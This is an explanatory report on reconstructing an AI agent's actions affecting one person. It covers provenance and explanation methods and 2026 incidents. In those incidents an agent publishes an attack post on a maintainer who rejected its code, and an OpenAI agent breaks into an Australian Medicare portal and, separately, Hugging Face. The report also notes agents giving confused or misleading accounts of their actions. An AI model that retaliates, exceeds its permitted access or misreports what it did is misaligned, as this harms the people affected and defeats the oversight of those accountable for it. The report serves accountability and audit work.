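# Reconstructing everything an AI agent did that affected a particular person

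## What would it mean to reconstruct what an agent did to one person?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through other software, often over many steps and with little supervision. Businesses use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, process invoices and write code. Some of these actions affect people who never used the agent. A booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel, or a workplace agent may change a record that a colleague relies on. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that such people never saw the prompt and "may discover the action only through its consequences".

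Reconstructing what an agent did to one person means joining every recorded action that affected that person into a single history, along with what each action drew on, what followed from it and who was responsible. This history, called a per-person reconstruction, is broader than a per-output explanation, which covers only why a system produced one particular output or decision. An investigator can sometimes tell that a record is missing, but the history cannot include an action that left no record anywhere.

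### How an agent runs

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write that an agent deals directly with the outside world, for example with a flight-booking site, whereas a chatbot deals only with its user. They add that an agent can work from loose instructions, unlike a conventional program such as a sorting routine, which does one fixed thing. Usually, a user states a goal in ordinary language and the system pursues it with tools such as a memory, a computer interface and a web browser (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Agents also delegate tasks to other agents, according to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

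Definitions of an AI agent differ at the edges. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, set working thresholds instead of choosing among them. A system had to be able to use its tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions, and it needed write access to a computer, meaning it could change things as well as view them. The European Union's AI Act does not define agents. It regulates "AI systems", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent meets every element of that broader term. Write access matters most for an affected person because it covers the emails, payments and database changes through which an agent reaches people other than its user.

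A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it produces a request, known as a tool call, that names a piece of outside software and specifies what to send it. A tool call might search the web, query a database or send an email. The program around the model, which Shi and DiFranzo call the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next response.

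A session is one continuous run of an agent, and a trace is the time-ordered record of the steps in a run. Vendors define these terms slightly differently. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a developer documentation page, divides a session into turns, each a cycle of work, and gives each turn its own trace. In its example, a turn lasted 97 seconds, and a main agent handed parts of its task to two other agents, called sub-agents. One ran a command while the other fetched documents. The trace contains 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, grouped by the agent that performed them. For each step, it can hold the inputs, the outputs, the duration and whether the step succeeded. Developers can filter sessions by model, status or date, but the page lists no filter for the person a step concerned. Even with a complete trace, someone may have to read many steps to find the ones that concerned a particular person.

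Runs can also be far longer than this one. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), which announced a service for hosting other companies' agents, describes infrastructure that keeps agents working for days. Each sub-agent there has its own context, the text available to the model when it produces a response. A sub-agent can therefore pass on a conclusion even if the material behind it was never in that sub-agent's context.

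According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the company's hosted agents by default lose whatever state they built up when a session ends. A developer can change this by attaching a memory store, a collection of text files that the agent reads and writes with its ordinary file tools. Every change to a file creates a permanent version, and the system attributes an agent's changes to the session that made them. An investigator can therefore find out when a note appeared and in which session, but not whether it was true. Anthropic warns that if an attacker gets malicious text into a store during one session, later sessions will read it as trusted memory. Honest mistakes can also carry over to later sessions this way.

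### Who is involved

The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. The EU AI Act calls roughly the same role a "deployer", defined as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to include providers, manufacturers, importers and distributors as well. The model vendor hosts the language model and keeps logs of the agent's calls to it. Tool providers run the outside software that the agent calls, such as a search engine or an email service. The affected person is anyone the agent's actions affect, whether or not they know it.

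Several of these parties may come between a human instruction and its final effect. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the sequence as user, agent, skill, tool, service, where a skill is an add-on that extends what the agent can do. This sequence is the delegation chain, and each company along it may hold only part of the trace.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each party can see when an agent relies on a vendor's model. It assumes that the vendor logs the input, output, time, session and account for each model call. The vendor does not see the agent's tools or what the agent does in the world. The operator controls the instructions, the tools and the machinery that runs them. The affected person sees only the effect and cannot trace it to a vendor, session or account. Large organisations can be in the same position, as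 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in 2026 when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems. If the operator runs a model on its own machines, there is no vendor and so there are no vendor logs.

The affected person often does not know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products they indexed do not, by default, tell users or third parties that they are AI. Nearly all of the products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This shortens the list of likely vendors but does little to identify the operator, because thousands of customers may run the same product. An investigator usually needs to find the agent instance, which is Chan and colleagues' term for a copy that serves a particular user and has its own history, tools and memory.

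The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, said in a 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they deploy. It also identified a new risk that added complexity could make it harder for people to exercise their rights over their information.

### An invented case: Ana Ruiz

In this invented case, Ana Ruiz applies for a flat through a letting agency that uses an AI agent to process applications. The agency sometimes shares applicants with a partner agency, which has its own AI agent.

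| Event | Session | Whose agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | Letting agency | The agent searches for Ana's name and attaches a namesake's debt judgment to her file. |
| E2 | 1 | Letting agency | The agent writes "payment risk" to its memory. |
| E3 | 2 | Letting agency | The agent reads the note and ranks Ana 19th of 40 applicants instead of 3rd. It sends no message. |
| E4 | 3 | Letting agency | A sub-agent passes the note to the partner agency. |
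| E5 | 4 | Partner agency | The partner's agent demands a double deposit from Ana. |
| E6 | 5 | Letting agency | A clean-up run deletes the original search results. |

Ana sees only E5. To her, it looks like an agency with strict terms wants a large deposit. If she complains, she will probably complain to the partner about the deposit. She has no reason to think of a court judgment against somebody else.

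The individual actions are ordinary. Nannini and colleagues list ranking candidates as a common task for recruitment agents and retrieving records as one for customer service agents. Nobody in the story means to harm Ana, and the only factual mistake is in E1. The later steps follow from that mistake and make it harder to find. The note in E2 gives no court, date or name that a reader could use to check it. In E3 Ana loses a good chance of getting the flat, and the step produces nothing that she could receive. It also affects some other applicants by moving them up the list, and they will be equally unaware of it. By E4 the note has left the company that wrote it. After E6 two agencies hold a judgment about Ana's finances whose original evidence is gone, unless a copy survives in a trace or with the search provider.

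### Five jobs

Putting together what happened to Ana, and then putting it right, takes five different kinds of work.

1. Record what the agents did. Somebody has to have kept an account of E1 to E5 as they happened, including the steps that sent no message, and that account has to outlast the deletion in E6.
2. Join the records to the person. Ana may be a name in one file, an applicant number in the ranking and an email address at the partner agency. Deciding which records in different places refer to the same person is called record linkage. E1 is a botched piece of record linkage, so an investigator who matches on names alone could repeat the error that caused the trouble.
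3. Find the operator. The deposit demand may lead Ana to the partner agency, but the letting agency's part in it is hidden from her. Where an agent telephones a stranger or visits a website under no name at all, an outsider starts with less. Operator tracing is the search for the account or organisation behind the agent.
4. Establish cause. This means working out which actions or parties made a difference, a task known as causal attribution. The partner might have asked for a double deposit anyway. Ana might have ranked 19th on her income.
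5. Obtain redress. Redress is whatever puts a wrong right: notice, correction, reversal, compensation or an apology. For Ana it would mean removing the judgment from her file, deleting the note at both agencies and restoring the normal deposit. The flat may already have gone to someone else, in which case only compensation is left.

The order depends on who is doing the work. A manager at the letting agency could open the traces and read forward from E1. Ana has to work backwards from E5. She must find an operator before she can ask anyone for records, and the partner's records, if she gets them, would point to a second operator she must also ask. Completing one job also does not complete the next. Proving that the partner agency's agent sent the demand, for example, would not lower Ana's deposit. Chan and colleagues separate attribution, which ties actions to agents and their users, from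 response, which covers reporting incidents and undoing what an agent did.

Public documentation of agents is lopsided in the same way. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents, 46 of them research papers. They found that 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, two clearly described a way to undo or repair an effect outside the system, and one clearly described a way to challenge an action. That one came from general work on contestable AI, not from work on a running agent. The sample is not representative, one person did most of the coding, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. The counts therefore measure only what outsiders can read, which is a good deal about the first job and very little about the fifth. Shi and DiFranzo's scheme follows a single action through seven stages, from permission to contestation. Ana's case needs a similar scheme that covers six actions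 and the links between them.

Nian and colleagues distinguish three similar terms that recur throughout the literature. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a system's property of producing, preserving and exposing enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

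In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they divide into five dimensions. It is doubtful that auditability is enough to make a system accountable, and the answer depends on how accountability is defined. Shi and DiFranzo use a definition from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, which requires a forum that can question an actor, pass judgment and require a correction or another consequence. Under the definition in *Auditable Agents*, the letting agency could meet the requirement with a thorough internal audit that traced the whole chain back to E1 and named the component at fault, even if Ana never learned of the audit and paid the double deposit. Under the definition Shi and DiFranzo use, the audit would count as evidence, but someone would also need the power to make the agency act on it.

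## Why is explaining each output not enough?

Most research on explaining AI has dealt with systems that make one prediction at a time, such as whether an applicant will pay the rent. Two common ways to explain a single output are feature attributions, which score how much each input affected the result, and counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Ana Ruiz could learn something true about the double deposit (E5) from either one without learning about any of the four events that came before it.

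### What the two methods deliver

The best-known attribution method is SHAP, which gives each input an importance value for one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. To find an input's share, an analyst adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the result changes when that input is added, and averages the changes. The shares add up to the difference between the result for this person and a baseline, such as the result for an average applicant. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to try, so in practice analysts approximate. An older method, LIME, avoids this problem by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case and taking the scores from that model, as *Algorithms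 to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains.

Suppose the partner agency's agent computes a risk score out of 100 and demands a double deposit when the score is above 50. The "payment risk" note and the short rental history in Ana's file are both unusual.

| Unusual inputs included | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither (an average applicant) | 20 |
| Short rental history only | 30 |
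| Note only | 55 |
| Both (Ana) | 75 |

The note adds 35 points if it comes first and 45 if it comes after the rental history, so its attribution is the average, 40. The rental history adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after the note, so its attribution is 15. Together they account for the 55-point difference between Ana's score and the average applicant's.

The counterfactual explanation comes from the same table. Without the note, Ana would have scored 30 and paid the normal deposit, but with a longer rental history she would still have scored 55. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions, partly because an organisation can give them without revealing how its model works.

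Both explanations are accurate. Neither shows that the note came from another company (E4), that it summarized a court judgment against somebody else (E1 and E2), or that it had already moved Ana down sixteen places in a ranking (E3). The methods don't check whether the inputs are true, so a false note gets the same attribution as a true one with the same wording. There may also be several counterfactuals to choose from. If a guarantor would have brought Ana's score down to 45, the partner could truthfully tell her to find a guarantor, and the judgment would stay in her file.

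### Effects with no decision to explain

Both methods need an output to explain and, usually, someone to ask about it. The letting agency could run SHAP on the ranking in E3, but Ana doesn't know there is a ranking to ask about. The methods fit E2 and E4 even less well, because writing a note and passing it on are not decisions about Ana in the ordinary sense and involve no score or threshold. The deposit demand still depended on both.

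This kind of quiet screening already happens on a large scale. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened job applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the algorithms recommended against 41.8% of applications. Because each position drew about 2,400 applications, the researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection without human review.

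An operator may also fail to keep the records that would reveal such effects. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people responsible for a system do not think to record something because they do not realise it matters. An agency that expects to explain its decisions will probably log them but not its agent's notes.

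### Errors that travel

A wrong input can originate far from the output it affects. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) gives the example of a faulty sensor whose reading causes cascading disruption in other systems. By the time anyone notices the disruption, its link to the sensor may be hard to see. The paper adds that organisations usually lose sight of data once it crosses a technical or company boundary, as Ana's note does in E4.

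Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of agents. To study single predictions, they trained classifiers to sort job adverts into IT and non-IT posts. They then altered the adverts slightly and checked whether the explanations still ranked the same words as important. The rankings were fairly stable for a simple classifier (a rank correlation of 0.86) and less stable for a neural network (0.61).

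The researchers collected agent traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks. A separate language model marked each run against six criteria, including whether the agent chose suitable tools and whether it kept a consistent picture of the task. In the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% for runs without it. The researchers describe a slow type of failure in which the early steps look reasonable but small inconsistencies build up, until the agent makes a final tool call that cannot be corrected.

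They then applied SHAP to the marks. It ranked the criteria associated with failure across all the runs but did not locate the fault in any particular run. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because six yes-or-no marks per run contain no information about individual steps. The samples are also small. The published percentages for the airline tasks fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper reports 28 and 22. The exact rates are uncertain, but the general pattern is plausible and resembles Ana's case, where the mistake stayed in memory for a whole session before it caused any harm.

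Newer methods are designed to explain an agent's behaviour over a whole run. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark for ranking the parts of a run, such as user messages, tool results and memory, by how much they contributed to a chosen behaviour. In E3, such a method could identify the memory note as the reason for Ana's low rank. But the search that led to the note happened in an earlier session, so an investigator would have to find that session's trace and repeat the analysis there. For E5, the investigator would also need traces from two companies.

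### Small effects that add up for one person

Suppose the letting agency had sent its note to ten partners, and each had asked Ana for a slightly larger deposit. Each of the ten explanations would correctly identify the note as the reason, but none would show that she now pays more wherever she applies. In their position paper *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can produce effects over weeks or months that no audit of single interactions detects. Measurements of such effects come mainly from studies of hiring.

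That research began with a worry about many organisations relying on the same algorithm, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, noted the concern that one shared algorithm could lock particular applicants out of a whole market. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, then gave the concern a measure. They call it outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. For individuals and *k* systems, the measure is:

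H = (share of people whom all *k* systems fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the share of people whom system 1 fails, and so on. The denominator is the share whom every system would fail if the failures were independent. H equals 1 when the observed share matches that figure and rises above 1 when failures fall on the same people more often than expected by chance. In one of the paper's examples, two systems each misjudge two people out of four. If they misjudge the same two, half the group suffers both errors, compared with the quarter expected by chance, so H is 2. If they misjudge different people, H is 0. Each system has a 50% error rate in both cases, so an auditor who examined only one system could not tell them apart.

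The researchers expected H to rise when systems share components. They first trained models for different tasks, either on the same people's data or on separate samples from the same source. They used 1,000 German credit records, US census data on 3.6 million people and records of 21,790 law students. Training on the same people's data generally raised H, while error rates stayed almost the same. In the census data, H was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so an audit by race would have missed most of the pattern.

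Sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. On celebrity photographs, the models trained from scratch had the highest homogenization (H), the opposite of the prediction. On four text datasets, the method that left the shared model unchanged produced the most homogenization, as predicted, but the datasets had no people in common and the researchers could measure only groups. All of these were benchmark tasks, some as trivial as detecting earrings, rather than real decisions such as hiring. Measuring effects on individuals would require linking each person's outcomes across organisations, which, according to the paper, privacy constraints may make impossible.

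The pymetrics records avoided this problem because a single vendor had given each applicant one ID across all its clients. Among people who applied to four positions, the algorithms recommended against 10% for all four. Among those who applied to ten, they recommended against 4% for all ten. If the algorithm for each position had independently recommended against the average 41.8% of applicants, those figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used a more careful baseline, built from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed figures exceeded it for every number of applications.

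Part of the reason is that pymetrics scores people on online games and reuses the results for 330 days, so one poor session can follow an applicant from one application to the next, much as the note follows Ana. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models and found that each applicant was recommended by at least 52. Even so, applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

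For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, rejection by every firm was about as common as expected by chance. The comparison suggests that the shared vendor caused the difference but does not prove it, because the two datasets also differ in countries, job types and success rates.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models, a different kind of system from the pymetrics algorithms, on simulated hiring in 76 occupations. Each model chose between two applicants for a vacancy, and the researchers varied one applicant's apparent race, sex and age. They counted that applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time. This happened in 5.6% of cases with the models' base versions and 17.3%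 with versions given further training to make them useful. With the further-trained versions, the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Most of the rise from the base versions came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, so some of it may be sound judgment about which candidate was weaker. The difference by age is harder to defend. The models were fairly small and saw only outlines of CVs, so the exact rates may not carry over to real recruitment.

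Using different models does not necessarily solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring markets that ranged from every firm using the same model to each firm picking one at random. According to Bone and colleagues' summary, some applicants were rejected by every model even when the models differed.

Some philosophers doubt that this kind of exclusion is a serious wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) looks at who ends up with a job instead of who passes the first screening, and suggests that even an extreme monoculture may be fairly benign. If there are more applicants than jobs, some people will go without under any system. They can reasonably object only if a cheap and feasible alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it onto others. This is a good argument against treating every high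 value of H as an injustice. It has less force when repeated rejections rest on a false record, because Ana can object to the use of her namesake's judgment whether or not the number of flats is fixed. To tell her situation from that of an applicant whom ten landlords rejected for ten good reasons, someone has to compare the ten decisions and the information behind each.

### Taking the whole process as the unit

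Two proposals from before the current generation of agents cover the process around an output as well as the output itself. Singh and colleagues introduced decision provenance, which means recording the data that went into a decision, the decision itself, its later effects, and the organisations involved at each point. They compare it to tracking goods through a supply chain.

In Ana's case, an investigator could start at E5, follow the note back to the letting agency in E4, and then reach the memory entry in E2 and the search in E1. This route would miss E3, because the ranking did not contribute to the deposit. To find E3, the investigator would have to trace every later use of the note forward from E2. Provenance records make it possible to trace in both directions, provided they cover reads from memory as well as writes.

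Software can capture provenance in two ways. Developers can program an application to report chosen events, which keeps the records focused but omits anything they did not foresee. Or the underlying platform can observe all the data that passes through it, which captures more but produces very large, complex records. Neither method works across companies unless the companies keep compatible records and are willing to share them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that trust is a problem, because they are asking organisations to keep evidence that could later make those organisations liable.

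Cobbe and colleagues also include the human decisions around the software. They call a process reviewable if its operators keep suitable records at every stage, from the decision to buy a system through the investigation of its results.

| Stage | Steps | A question for Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Did anyone consider applicants who share a name? |
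| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Did anyone test the system on matching court records to people? |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | What did the agent write down, and who received it? |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What evidence survived the clean-up run in E6? |

The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body mostly ask whether it followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but they must consider relevant information, ignore irrelevant information and not rely on incorrect facts. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the method without arguing that these duties should bind private firms. With this method, a reviewer who knew nothing about how the model works could establish that the letting agency had relied on another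 person's judgment.

They also warn against recording everything, which creates privacy and surveillance risks and can make the useful part hard to find. Incomplete records, however, may suggest that the fault lies in the wrong place. If only the partner agency had kept records, its deposit rule would look like the cause of Ana's trouble.

Both papers propose frameworks, and neither tests a working system. The frameworks are organised around data and decisions rather than people. Singh and colleagues come closest to a per-person history when they suggest that provenance could help an organisation list what data it holds about a person and where that data went. Someone would still have to combine these lists from different companies.

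### Asking the agent

An agent's explanation of its actions is easy to get, because language models answer such questions fluently and many agents write out their reasoning as they work. Written reasoning can be persuasive even when it is misleading. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that these accounts can diverge from what actually drove the behaviour, especially where tool results, memory updates or retrieved documents dominated the later steps. They recommend checking each stated intention against the logged action, the tool's output and the resulting change of state, and reporting any mismatch.

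An account that an agent gives later is weaker still, because the model produces it from its context at that moment, which may lack information that was there when it acted. If Ana asked the partner's agent about her deposit, it could cite only the payment-risk note, because nothing earlier reached it. The letting agency's agent would do little better after E6 deleted the search results. Even a sincere answer would leave out E1, and it might fill the gap with a plausible reason, such as Ana's income.

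Operators' accounts can be just as uninformative. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, observe that "autonomous behaviour" is often treated as a complete explanation of a failure, even though it identifies nobody responsible. They argue that people chose the agent's permissions and objectives, and approved its deployment. An agency that told Ana "the system decided" would leave out its own choice to let an agent attach court records to files without a check.

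### What per-output explanation does well

Explaining one output takes far less work than reconstructing a full history, because the operator needs only one model and one set of inputs, and nothing from another company. It also exposes less data. Ana's full history would include the ranking of 39 other applicants and the debts of another person with her name, and it would create a new file about Ana that somebody would have to protect. For a complaint about one decision based on correct information, the explanation is probably all the person needs.

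It also gives people something to contest. Wachter and colleagues discuss using counterfactual explanations to understand a decision, contest it and change future ones. If the partner told Ana that a payment-risk note had doubled her deposit, she could deny the claim and ask where it came from. If the explanation also named the note's source, she could go directly to the letting agency. Cobbe and colleagues object that explanations leave the work to the people affected, who often have little choice about dealing with the system. Ana would have to do that work while looking for somewhere to live.

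These methods are still needed after a reconstruction, even where full records exist. Singh and colleagues see provenance as a way to find the component that needs attention, which an auditor can then examine with the usual tools for explaining models. The letting agency's trace might show that its agent read the note just before it ranked Ana 19th, but someone would have to run the ranking again without the note to find out whether it moved her down the list.

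## What happened when people tried to reconstruct an agent's actions?

Ana's case is invented, so its table of events could list everything. In three real cases from 2026, investigators had to build such a table from whatever evidence they could get. One began with a hostile blog post about a software developer, another with an agent's visit to an Australian government website, and a third with a break-in at Hugging Face. All three agents left records, but different people held different parts of them.

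### The agent that wrote about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. In February 2026 he rejected code from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then wrote and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers and connect it to the internet.

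Shambaugh knew that an agent had written the post, but not who ran it or whether that person had told it to attack anyone. Within days, he set out two possible explanations in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. A human might have asked for the post, or might have written an instruction to retaliate into SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. Or the agent might have come up with the post by itself while following harmless instructions, such as to be helpful and resourceful. Both the operator and the agent can edit SOUL.md, so a hostile line in the file would not show which explanation was right unless someone knew who had added it.

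Shambaugh did not have the file's history, but he could see the agent's public activity. GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code, puts a time on every comment and code submission. Shambaugh asked readers to help him analyse these times, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how. Shambaugh then collected and published a fuller set of data. He found that the agent had worked in one continuous block of 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, acting at regular intervals day and night. It published the post 8 hours in.

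A person typing everything by hand would have had to sleep, so this is good evidence that software was doing the work, but much weaker evidence about who decided to attack Shambaugh. One sentence from the operator on Tuesday afternoon, or a private message seven hours into the block, could have produced the same public pattern. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but he thought the result mostly reflected when American users were active, because the agent spent so much time replying to other people.

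The agent's own account did not help. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that its operator had told it after the incident not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. But in the same discussion, it claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that advice. Shambaugh called the comment confused and put little weight on it.

He also asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished. Because anyone could claim to be the operator, he asked claimants to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A claimant who passes this test controls the agent's accounts, but their identity is still unverified and the rest of their story could be false. Finding an operator who doesn't come forward takes other methods, which are described later in this report.

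The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They said they had switched between models from several vendors, so no single company could see everything the agent did. If each vendor logged its own calls, as Chocron and colleagues assume, even a fully cooperative vendor could have supplied only part of the history. The operator was best placed to hold the rest but had the most to lose by publishing it.

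In a follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed it and 5% that a human had been posing as an agent. These figures are one well-informed person's judgement, not a calculation. The GitHub data supports the 5% figure fairly well, but the split of the remaining 95% depends much more on how far one trusts the operator.

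Shambaugh argued that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than many people thought. Either one person can now order targeted harassment that nobody can trace, or an agent can start harassing people by itself, and both are alarming. This is a reasonable warning about the technology, but anyone deciding what the operator owes Shambaugh would want to know which one occurred, because ordering an attack and leaving an agent unattended are different faults.

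The post also had indirect effects. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full GitHub discussion. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. He guessed that an AI tool had invented them because his blog blocks AI systems from reading it. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and the reporter apologised.

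A complete trace of MJ Rathbun's actions would not contain those quotations, because they came from a different tool at a different organisation. They still belong in a history of what AI did to Shambaugh that week. They were also much easier to correct, because there was a named reporter and a publisher with a reputation to protect. Shambaugh made the same contrast, saying that readers of Ars Technica knew whom to be unhappy with.

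### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where anyone can download figures about Australia's publicly funded health care. In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. It then broke into the Medicare website and retrieved both public and non-public data.

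Much of what the public knows about the timing comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a government minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a chronology. The main dates, in Australian Eastern Standard Time, are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal. |
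| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally. |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia. |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff see the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident. |
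| 10 November | The government releases 18 recommendations from a review. |
| 23 November | The minister tables the emails and text messages. |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. It found the incident during a broader review of old training and test activity, which it began after the Hugging Face break-in in July (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). According to Information Age, the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without the break-in, the Australian incident might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

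OpenAI said it delayed the report so it could investigate and give the government a full account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. Its email had gone to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email.

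Published accounts give two dates for the access. The chronology has 19 June, but Albanese said 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Both can be right because Australian Eastern Standard Time is ten hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which computer logs often use. When it was 4am to 5am on 19 June in Canberra, it was 6pm to 7pm on 18 June in UTC, and late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

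The same mix-up probably explains the delay in the headline of Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). There are 84 days between 18 June and 10 September, but the first date is American and the second is Australian. The email arrived when it was still 9 September in San Francisco, and the gap is 83 days in either time zone. One day makes little difference here, but an investigator matching two organisations' logs by date could miss a connection.

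### How far can anyone check "no evidence"?

According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company also said it had found "no evidence" of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, which is the most important statement in the case for anyone with a Medicare record. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported much the same position from the government on 24 September, with investigations still under way.

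Some support for it does not depend on OpenAI's review. The portal exists to publish aggregate figures about groups, not individual patients. Coker describes its contents as non-sensitive. Smalley and Greig say it contains private information, although they also report that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. Non-public information is easily confused with personal information, but an internal file name, for example, can be non-public without being about anybody. If the server held no personal records, the agent could not have read any there. The public cannot tell whether the server also offered a way into more sensitive systems, though Services Australia can.

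An outsider would also need to compare OpenAI's trace of the agent with any logs Services Australia has of the requests its server received between 4am and 5am that morning. If the two agreed about which files the agent had opened, the evidence would be strong, because neither organisation controls the other's logs. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and "supporting evidence", so the agency's staff may have been able to make this comparison. Nobody else can repeat it from the tabled documents, because they contain only correspondence.

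The agency's evidence also calls for caution, because Services Australia did not notice the access when it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that at a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion that the access "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The agency may still have useful logs, since a server can record a request that nobody looks at for months. But the search for evidence began almost three months late, with the operator's own description as the guide to what to look for.

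Finding no evidence is informative only if the review would probably have found evidence had there been any. Suppose an outsider initially thought there was a 10% chance that the agent had reached personal records. If the review would catch 90% of such cases, finding nothing would reduce that chance to about 1%. If it would catch only 30%, the chance would still be about 7%. These numbers are illustrative, and an outsider has little basis for choosing between the two detection rates. The portal holds aggregate data, which is a reason to start well below 10%. The reassurance is therefore probably correct, although it comes mostly from the two organisations most accountable for what happened.

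In September, Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server, while Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. The email, which ABC News later obtained, made this detail easier to check because it mentioned the small test file. OpenAI had therefore told the agency about a written file before Albanese spoke. Someone who compared only the public statements could have concluded that the two sides disagreed about it.

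Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reported that the government released the official review's recommendations on 10 November without the findings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) has since published the review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. The review also acknowledged that AI developers "have the greatest visibility" of how their models behave, which is why an outside check is so difficult. One of its recommendations is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set time limits.

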